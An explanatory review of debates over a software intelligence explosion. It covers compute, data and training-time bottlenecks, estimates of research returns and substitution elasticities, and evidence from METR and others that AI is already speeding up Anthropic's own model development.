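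The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity, because the outcome depends on returns over the whole process. Returns could be high for three doublings and then collapse, or start low and improve later. Ord still regards high returns as some evidence for an explosion and low returns as some evidence against one. But small differences in returns near the dividing line lead to very different futures, and the available measurements are too rough to detect those differences.

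Ord's second criticism is that these models describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of AI labour, rather than in intelligence. If software efficiency keeps doubling, the same chips run more and more copies of an equally capable researcher. Ord thinks this may give a lower bound on progress, since AI could also use its research to become smarter. But he warns that unlimited effective compute might still leave a system weak at some kinds of work. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks that a computer can mark, and choosing a worthwhile research question may not be such a task. Davidson and Houlden include greater intelligence by converting it into an equivalent number of extra copies, so this criticism applies especially to their conversion of 1.4 into 2.8.

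Ord also shows that the hyperbolic formula unrealistically assumes that the time researchers need for each round of improvement can shrink toward zero. With a first doubling of three months and r at 1.2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 27 months. If every round takes at least a week, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so progress cannot reach infinity in that time, however large the gain from each round.

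Progress could still accelerate under those conditions. Ord suggests that it might speed up while AI shortens each round, continue at a much faster exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off as AI approaches a limit. He does not find this reassuring. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

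## Would limits on computing power, training time or data prevent a software explosion?

A shortage of computing power could prevent a software explosion, but long training runs and a shortage of data would probably only slow it down. Most of the estimates of r in the previous section count researchers, but AI research also requires experiments, which run on chips. In a software explosion, the AI workforce might grow a thousandfold while the stock of chips stayed the same. Forethought's Eth and Davidson therefore name fixed computing power and the months it takes to train each new model as the two main obstacles.

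### The case that computing power is the limit

Davidson sets out the sceptic's case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). On this view, researchers can't tell by thinking alone which changes to a training method will work, so they have to try them. Better researchers would waste fewer experiments, but eventually they would have little waste left to cut. New ideas would still get harder to find and need more experiments, so progress on the same chips would slow however many researchers there were.

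The argument depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, as gas and electricity can in heating a house. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like taxis and drivers. Economists often describe both cases with one formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

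Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power available for research, L is the intellectual labour of people and AI systems, and α is the weight given to computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

Suppose K, L and Y all start at 1, the two inputs have equal weight, and the stock of chips never changes. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and Y = 2L/(L + 1). Multiplying the number of researchers by ten speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8, and no number of researchers can more than double its pace. For any negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so Y can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ). If σ is about 0.71, then ρ is −0.4 and the limit is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

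| Elasticity (σ) | ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | 25,000 | No ceiling |

A ceiling on the pace of progress eventually ends any explosion, because ideas keep getting harder to find after the pace stops rising. But if the ceiling is high, a great deal of progress can happen first. An explosion isn't guaranteed even without a ceiling. At σ = 1 with equal weights, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, so r would have to be above 2 for progress to keep accelerating.

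Epoch AI, in a post that Davidson quotes, cited an estimate that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that the same value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson replies that such estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. He adds that the estimates measure only the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. He also argues that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because companies eventually adapt how they work to the inputs they have.

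These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't establish the right one. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the LessWrong copy of Davidson's note, pointed out a further problem: the ceilings depend on the assumption that labour and computing power are equally scarce today. If a company had the same chips but employed only one slow researcher, Bob, the same formula would imply that billions of superintelligences could work only a few times faster than Bob, a speed that real companies already far exceed.

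The commenter adds that the computing power available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour has grown by only three or four. If the two are strong complements, labour should now be the scarcer input, and adding AI researchers should help a great deal until chips become scarce again. This is a strong objection to a ceiling as low as 2 or 6, but there is still a ceiling if σ is below 1.

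### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, the price of computing power from chip rental rates, and wages from financial statements where available and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. They had no yearly figures for research computing. According to a press report, OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was a third of its training computing, so they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year.

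Their estimate of σ comes from what companies bought as prices changed. σ is the percentage by which computing power per employee goes up when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. The basic version of the model gave σ = 2.58, which means computing power and labour are strong substitutes in that version.

The second version replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning test runs about as large as a leading model's training run. A company with 100 units of research computing can run ten such tests when a leading model takes 10 units to train, but only one when it takes 100. This version gave σ = −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is within its margin of error of zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

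As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, companies spent a growing share of their money on it. In the basic version, they were replacing labor with cheaper computing power. The second version instead considers the price of a single near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because leading models grew so quickly. By this measure, companies were spending more on something that was becoming more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

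Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu fixed research computing at a third of training computing, so the number of near-frontier experiments in their data never changes, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The basic version has better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. It fell from 2.58 to roughly zero.

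Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks gave similar results, with σ between 1.5 and 2.8 in the basic version and between −0.8 and 0.1 in the other. But when they calculated the price of computing power differently, the basic estimate fell to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, though it is below the dividing line of 1. With equal weights, it would cap progress at about 325 times the starting pace, although the margin of error includes 1.

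According to Whitfill and Wu, if σ is above 1, the condition on r determines whether an explosion happens. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires software progress that would speed up even with a fixed human staff, which they find fairly implausible. The conclusion for σ below 1 assumes that better software doesn't let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

### Can the same chips support more experiments?

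Davidson rejects that assumption. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models and twice as many AI researchers. Because both inputs double, neither limits the other, and the outcome again depends on r, whatever the value of σ.

This would answer the objection completely if experiments on models of a fixed ability remained useful. But if researchers have to test ideas on models close to the newest one, more efficient training doesn't help. It improves the leading model and the test models alike, so the company can still run only as many of these tests as before.

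Davidson points out that training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is some evidence that researchers can manage with smaller tests. The evidence would be stronger if the progress had come from many separate inventions, but Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gain came from running a few methods at a larger scale.

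Smaller experiments can help a great deal at first. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu note that this factor doesn't change the conditions for an explosion if it stays the same. For experiments to keep up with a growing workforce, AI researchers would have to learn to predict the behaviour of full-sized models from smaller and smaller tests. Some advances may not show up in small tests at all, which would fit Epoch AI's evidence that the largest advances needed a lot of computing power.

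Because advances can depend on scale, Davidson suggests in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training runs stopped growing. This would halve r, which he thinks could very plausibly block an explosion. His estimate with Houlden that r is 1.2 already includes a reduction of nearly this size, so halving that estimate would count the same problem twice.

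Choosing experiments better is another way to save computing power. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. AI systems have not always chosen experiments well. In *MLS-Bench* (May 2026), five AI agents worked on five problems in training language models. Under the usual rules, each could make three full runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In a second test, the agents could divide the computing power of the first two runs among experiments of any size, but their results generally got worse. Later systems may do better, but this suggests that an AI system able to write research code won't necessarily spend a research budget well.

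Taking all these replies together, Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a thousand times the labour would make progress 10 to 32 times as fast. He gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone would multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year. That estimate is a tentative judgement rather than the result of a model, and he says computing power could become a limit much sooner or much later than he expects.

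### Testing it

Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for Epoch AI, that existing data can't settle whether these limits would prevent a software explosion. Counts of published papers miss ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, the transformer relies on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a lot to work on image recognition. Figures from AI companies miss academic research. Researchers also have only an average rate of software progress, so they have to assume the rate was constant.

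Their own calculation for OpenAI shows how much depends on the role of computing power. Since late 2022, software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, while research computing has grown about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85. Computing takes about two-thirds of research spending, so they give it two-thirds of the weight:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

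If the number of AI researchers then grew while computing power stayed fixed, only labour's one-third share of the weight would count. At σ = 1, this reduces the effective r to about 0.32, far below the threshold of 1. The same reduction also brings all of Ho and Whitfill's other estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller adjustment for fixed experimental computing power, lowering r from 4 to 3.

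Other models reach different results largely because their assumptions differ. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental computing as the only input to algorithmic research. In its model, halving the growth of computing power therefore halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, or reduces it by about 45% if staff are also an input. By contrast, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out those needed for experiments and training.

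In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to do them with less computing power. If AI only became cheaper to run, the tasks that people still had to do would delay the rest. If it only took over more tasks, a company would have to divide the same chips among more and more of them. The estimated return from cheaper AI is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. That percentage is probably too high, because the model leaves out the shortage of experiments.

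Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they invent. They would also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure how much software progress comes from better data. Patel and Han have since addressed the data question at small scale by comparing old and new training data.

Some AI benchmarks now measure how agents use a budget. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same agent using the same model tended to score higher when it used more of its computing budget, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. But the agents decided how much to use, so an agent may have used more because its search was already going well. Assigning budgets at random would remove this problem. The *RSIGym* (2026) test environment lets experimenters change an agent's total budget while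 keeping everything else the same.

*TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. The AI researcher has 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and a separate agent writes and runs the code, so programming skill matters less. Such tests can show whether better choices save computing power in small projects. Testing whether the savings carry over to the largest models would require a full-sized training run, which Ho and Whitfill accept that few organisations can afford.

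### The months that training takes

Even with enough chips, each new generation of AI might require a training run of about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this would delay an explosion without stopping it, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner. If a new method needs half as much computation, the company can train an equally capable model on the same chips in half the time.

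Suppose software efficiency must double five times before research becomes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, an AI company must also halve its training time, which uses up one more doubling. The pace of progress then doubles after every six efficiency doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If research would otherwise become twice as fast after a single doubling, the company needs two, a proportionally much larger delay.

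The delay is also larger if AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. A simple simulation in the same note starts with software progress at about ten times today's pace and gives these times until the formula reaches infinity:

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
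| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Training time is therefore a good argument against an explosion that takes weeks, but a weak one against an explosion that takes a year or two. The calculation assumes that a company can keep dividing a training run among its chips as the run gets shorter. If it can't, the delay could be much longer. Improvements that don't need a new training run, such as better tools, would avoid the delay.

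### Will the data run out?

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), thinks a shortage of data will slow an intelligence explosion, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports. AI research requires skills such as designing experiments, running huge computing clusters and choosing what to study, and much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, developers would need months of recordings and the first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to stretch the takeoff by several years.

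Peter McIntyre's company, which builds practice environments for training AI, has already run into this problem. It needs expert attackers to design its exercises in resisting malicious instructions, and the number it can hire is limited. Davidson accepts that missing data could significantly delay the point at which AI can do all AI research. He disagrees with the sceptics mainly about what happens after that point.

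He expects no shortage in the quantity of data, because better software needs less data to reach the same ability, and researchers can reuse data in many experiments. Quality is a harder problem. Developers now get much of their best data from human experts and existing software, but once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist.

AI would also lose the advantage of abundant training data when it invented new methods. Today's models learn how transformers work from millions of articles, discussions and programs written by people. No such material would exist for a method that an AI system had just discovered, and current AI needs far more examples than a person does. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on the methods it invented. Davidson calls this disadvantage the "paradigm tax".

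He argues that both problems would slow every stage by about the same proportion. If successive improvements that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

This works only if the handicap stays constant. If it made the first improvement take 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. The handicap could grow like this because an AI system has to think for longer to produce examples better than its usual work, and that thinking uses the same fixed stock of chips. The risk from poor data is therefore partly a risk from limited computing power. By some guesses, AI companies already spend around 20% of their computing power on generating data.

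Learning jobs outside AI research is a separate problem. Dwarkesh Patel suspects that AI will need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Davidson replies that an AI system that was superhuman at AI research could first invent a way to learn from far fewer examples. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so learning from little practice is possible, though the teenager has already spent years learning how the physical world works. Davidson adds that learning methods often transfer well even when trained models don't. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, to train networks that mastered each game.

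If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from in each one. Many companies would refuse to take part because their data protects them from competitors. Davidson expects exclusive agreements and competition to overcome most of this resistance within about a year of a software explosion. His timetable seems optimistic for industries with strict regulation or little competition. But if hospitals or banks refused, that would mainly delay the use of AI in their own work, since an AI company doesn't need their records to improve its training methods.

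## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is already speeding up its own development at Anthropic, according to a November 2026 METR study. METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, and that AI accounts for most of the difference. That falls well short of an intelligence explosion, in which each gain would have to cause a faster or larger one. A company can get a large speed-up from AI without such a chain, just as it could by hiring more people.

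### Share, speed-up and acceleration

People on both sides of this debate often confuse what share of research work AI does, how much this speeds up research, and whether the speed-up keeps growing.

Suppose coding takes 30% of a team's research time and AI removes 80% of that coding time. The team saves 24% of its total time, so the same research takes 76% as long and goes about 1.3 times as fast (1/0.76). The team could truthfully say that AI does 80% of its coding, but its research has sped up by only about a third. Even if AI removed all the coding time, research would go only about 1.4 times as fast.

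| Share of research time that AI saves | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 24% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Automating the last tasks speeds up research the most. Saving the first half of the team's time doubles the speed of research, and so does raising the time saved from 90% to 95%. AI's share of the work can therefore rise for years with little visible effect before the effect becomes very large. All these figures assume that the team spends the time it saves on equally useful research and has enough chips for the extra experiments.

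Faster research speeds up AI progress by a smaller proportion, because part of that progress comes from more computing power. Suppose software and compute each contribute half, which is close to what Ho and colleagues found for recent models, and compute grows no faster than before. If research then goes 1.3 times as fast, overall progress goes only 1.15 times as fast.

If AI makes research 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI, both this year and next, progress is faster than before but steady. It accelerates only if each year's models raise that multiplier for the next year, perhaps to 1.6 and then 2.2, by enough to offset ideas getting harder to find.

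### What the companies count

Most of the companies' own figures are about AI's share of the work. The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80% of the code the company puts into use, and that each engineer now produces about eight times as much code as a few years ago.

In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work. Anthropic was also rating its own product, and it used its own models to do so. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

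The index is weak evidence of how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude had eliminated all the time staff used to spend on this 26% of the work, and had helped with nothing else, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be lower, because supervising Claude takes time, or higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much the eightfold rise in the amount of code has sped up research. He argues that if AI-written code is as good as the old code and no wordier, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He gives this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

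The argument depends on how far code can replace other work. At one extreme, every line of code needs a fixed amount of thinking. A researcher who used to spend half the day coding could then at most double their output of code, even if AI wrote it instantly, because the thinking would fill the whole day. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Kwa's note worked through this case. Under the same assumption, an eightfold rise would require coding to have taken up at least seven-eighths of the day.

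In a more flexible model, extra code can partly replace other work. This is the σ = 1 case of the formula for labour and computing power, applied to coding and everything else a researcher does. If coding and the other work have equal weight, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If coding has a weight of one third, the same increase in code doubles output.

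The assumption about wordiness is the weakest part. If Claude writes three lines where a person would have written one, the real increase in code is less than threefold and the gain in research falls from 2.8 to about 1.6. Line counts can't show whether the assumption is right, but Anthropic could check it by having people compare samples of old and new code.

That lower figure matches an outside estimate. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from shortly before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, puts the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to about 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic. The rise came partly from better models and partly from people learning to use them, including by moving to projects where AI helps more. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect on AI progress would have been smaller.

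OpenAI has set a target of having an AI researcher by March 2028, instead of publishing a comparable index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" toward that target. Naam found slow growth in the company's data on real research tasks, which is less encouraging.

### Why staff estimates run high

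METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI tools had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was about three times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, and METR gives reasons to doubt even the value estimate.

The two answers differ partly because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose an engineer uses AI to make a set of charts in ten minutes instead of four hours, which is a 24-fold speed-up. Without AI, the engineer wouldn't have made the charts, because they were worth only half an hour of work. The gain is therefore twenty minutes. Surveys of speed-up would record the 24-fold figure, even though the effect on research depends on the twenty minutes gained. METR calls this task substitution, and distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new ones and the gain in value.

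Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning the tasks. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools on their own projects. The tools have improved greatly since then. METR tried to repeat the study, but as the tools improved, more programmers took them up and fewer were willing to work without them, so the sample was no longer representative. METR announced a new design in February 2026.

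In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic drew on a survey of its own staff to judge how much risk came from AI doing its research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found the conclusion inadequately supported, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the way Anthropic framed them could have affected the answers. More fundamentally, METR objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

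By October, according to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The answers came from informal polls on the company's Slack, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November study is more informative because it measured what Anthropic produced. METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 key employees. They received benchmark scores for unreleased models, past data on training efficiency, figures for computing power and headcount, and records of spending on running AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small number of items it considered too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group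 says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale using the method Ho, Denain and colleagues described. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

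METR's overall judgement is more cautious than that interval. METR estimates that the current pace on well-specified tasks is around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Newer scores from unreleased models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz points out that one could still argue this from released models alone. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR's public chart includes scores for internal models alongside those of released ones.

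METR estimates that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from the use of AI, though it calls this number very uncertain, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the central figure, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, which would mean that AI's contribution has grown since.

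Employees told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does little entirely on its own, although METR saw some signs that this would soon change. A company can therefore double its pace while people still run the research. In February, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility.

A figure of 1.9 for the company is easier to reconcile with a figure of 12 from its staff than it seems. If half of progress comes from compute, and compute kept growing at its old rate, the other half must have advanced 2.8 times as fast to bring the total to 1.9, so researchers would have nearly tripled their useful output. That is still far below 12, but people who save time on some tasks still have to do the others at the old speed, and not everyone has a task at which the model excels.

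METR lists several reasons why the estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the models may have improved less at tasks that are hard to check. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But automating more of the research might speed it up more than the trend so far suggests.

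METR also saw no evidence that the limits discussed in the previous section, shortages of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data, would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic's supply of chips keeps growing, so the finding is weak evidence about a software explosion, in which the supply would be fixed.

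Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might hold progress back. METR could still publish its conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing evidence. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable motive, but the cuts leave the public relying on one organisation's reading of evidence that, METR says, both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret.

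### Does the study contradict Anthropic?

METR's headline figure of a twofold speed-up is close to Anthropic's own estimates, although Anthropic has said that it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The technical document that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

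METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values well below and well above double, and its trend covers only one year. The study therefore can't refute a claim about a sustained doubling, but it makes the claim much less reassuring, because a company at 1.9 times and rising may reach that threshold before it has enough data to confirm it.

METR disagrees with the risk report that Anthropic published in August. According to KSL, METR read both the public version and a private one, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and thinks that Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. McCandlish has not said whether he agrees with her. He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, that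 AI is speeding up the research by an amount that is hard to determine, and that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to the policy.

### What outsiders can see

Researchers without access to a company's data have to look for acceleration in public benchmark results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted results that had been held back. This is a better test than how closely a curve fits the existing points, because a flexible curve can fit almost any history and still forecast badly. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

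Epoch AI attributes that acceleration to reasoning models, as Ho and colleagues did for 2024, so the acceleration is poor evidence of a feedback loop. METR's comparison partly avoids this problem because its baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes the first reasoning models. Their arrival therefore can't explain why the pace rose afterwards.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and announced Mythos two months after that. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote that this might be the beginning of an acceleration led by Anthropic, but that it was too early to tell. Short gaps between releases prove little, because releases can bunch together for commercial reasons. METR's later figures are evidence that Todd was right to take the possibility seriously.

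Public tests are also becoming less useful. On 20 November, METR published new evaluations of how well models do AI research, and wrote in its summary that these abilities are rising quickly and are increasingly hard to measure. METR also found limits to the models' judgement, which matters because choosing what to try is the part of research that would remain once AI did all the coding.

Anthropic's models do a good part of the work of producing their successors, and an outside group with access to the data thinks they have sped it up substantially. In December 2025 a sceptic could still fairly say that recursive self-improvement had gone sixty years without validation, but this is no longer true if the term means AI helping to produce its successors. Good made a much stronger prediction. He expected machines that design better machines to leave people far behind, and nobody has observed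 this.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

People who run AI research take that stronger possibility seriously without claiming that it has begun. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI helped write *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which treats the explosion as hypothetical.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even when the number of people, the number of chips and all other outside inputs stay fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, a stricter definition than Good's. In their view, fully automating research would not guarantee either one.

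The basic model has two loops. In the first, existing algorithms make new improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, called the core loop, better algorithms produce a more capable AI system, which then helps find more improvements. The strength of each loop is the percentage by which a 1% gain in efficiency raises the output of new improvements. If the two percentages add up to more than 1%, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

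For example, when r is 1.2, the first loop contributes about 0.17. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency also makes AI helpful enough to raise the output of new improvements by another 0.5%. The core loop then contributes 0.5, for a total of 0.67. The company moves faster than it would without AI, but with fixed staff and chips its progress still slows down. The core loop would have to contribute more than 0.83 for progress to sustain itself.

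Cunningham and colleagues then use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the loop's actual strength. By their calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, 15% makes research four times as productive, while 9% makes it 2.4 times as productive. So the loop could be speeding up research very noticeably and still be too weak to sustain acceleration.

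Cunningham and colleagues call the 9% a rough calculation. It starts from engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and such estimates tend to be too high. If these are, the true return is lower and the loop is further from the threshold. But the return has been rising, so an average since the launch of coding agents probably understates its present value. The researchers conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but based on their model they can't rule it out in the near future.

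Naam calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it needs to be only about two-thirds stronger. If the return per point is rising steadily, the smaller gap could close within a few generations of models, but closing the larger one would probably require a different kind of AI system.

Better data would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR saw some of this information at Anthropic, but it was not made public.

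They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI systems could improve rapidly at the measurable parts of AI research, such as making a training program run faster, but much more slowly at running a hospital or a factory. The loop could then sustain itself while the rest of the economy changed little. METR's evidence is about well-specified tasks, so it fits a narrow acceleration at least as well as a broad one.

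### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction into a formula made of things one could in principle measure:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing limited the effect. χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next system. σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

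Suppose an advance could make later research 20% more productive, but people can't check AI's ideas fast enough, so the actual benefit is only 10%. R is then 1.25 if further progress has also become 8% harder, or 0.8 if it has become 12.5% harder. A company could raise R without a smarter model by checking ideas faster. But removing people from the process might lower R if more of the AI system's bad ideas got through and failed later.

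Like Cunningham and colleagues, Burtsev finds that the dividing line doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is. It also doesn't depend on how many researchers or chips a company has. Doubling both speeds up progress but also uses up the easy discoveries faster, so R stays the same. A company may therefore be progressing very quickly with R below 1. It may also have crossed the line without anyone noticing, because amplification is slow when R is only slightly above 1.

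A benchmark trend alone can't show whether R is above or below 1, and METR's figure of 1.9 is compatible with either. To find out, researchers would need to measure how much AI helps and how much harder research gets over several generations of models, and nobody has published such measurements.

The length of the development cycle limits how fast an intelligence explosion can go, just as delayed neutrons limited how fast the chain reaction could grow in Fermi's reactor. In Burtsev's model, a small gain can't grow by more than a factor of R in each cycle, however many researchers and chips a company adds. If R is 1.25 and an improvement takes six months to produce a better research system, the gain takes at least 19 months to double. With a three-month cycle, it takes at least a little over nine.

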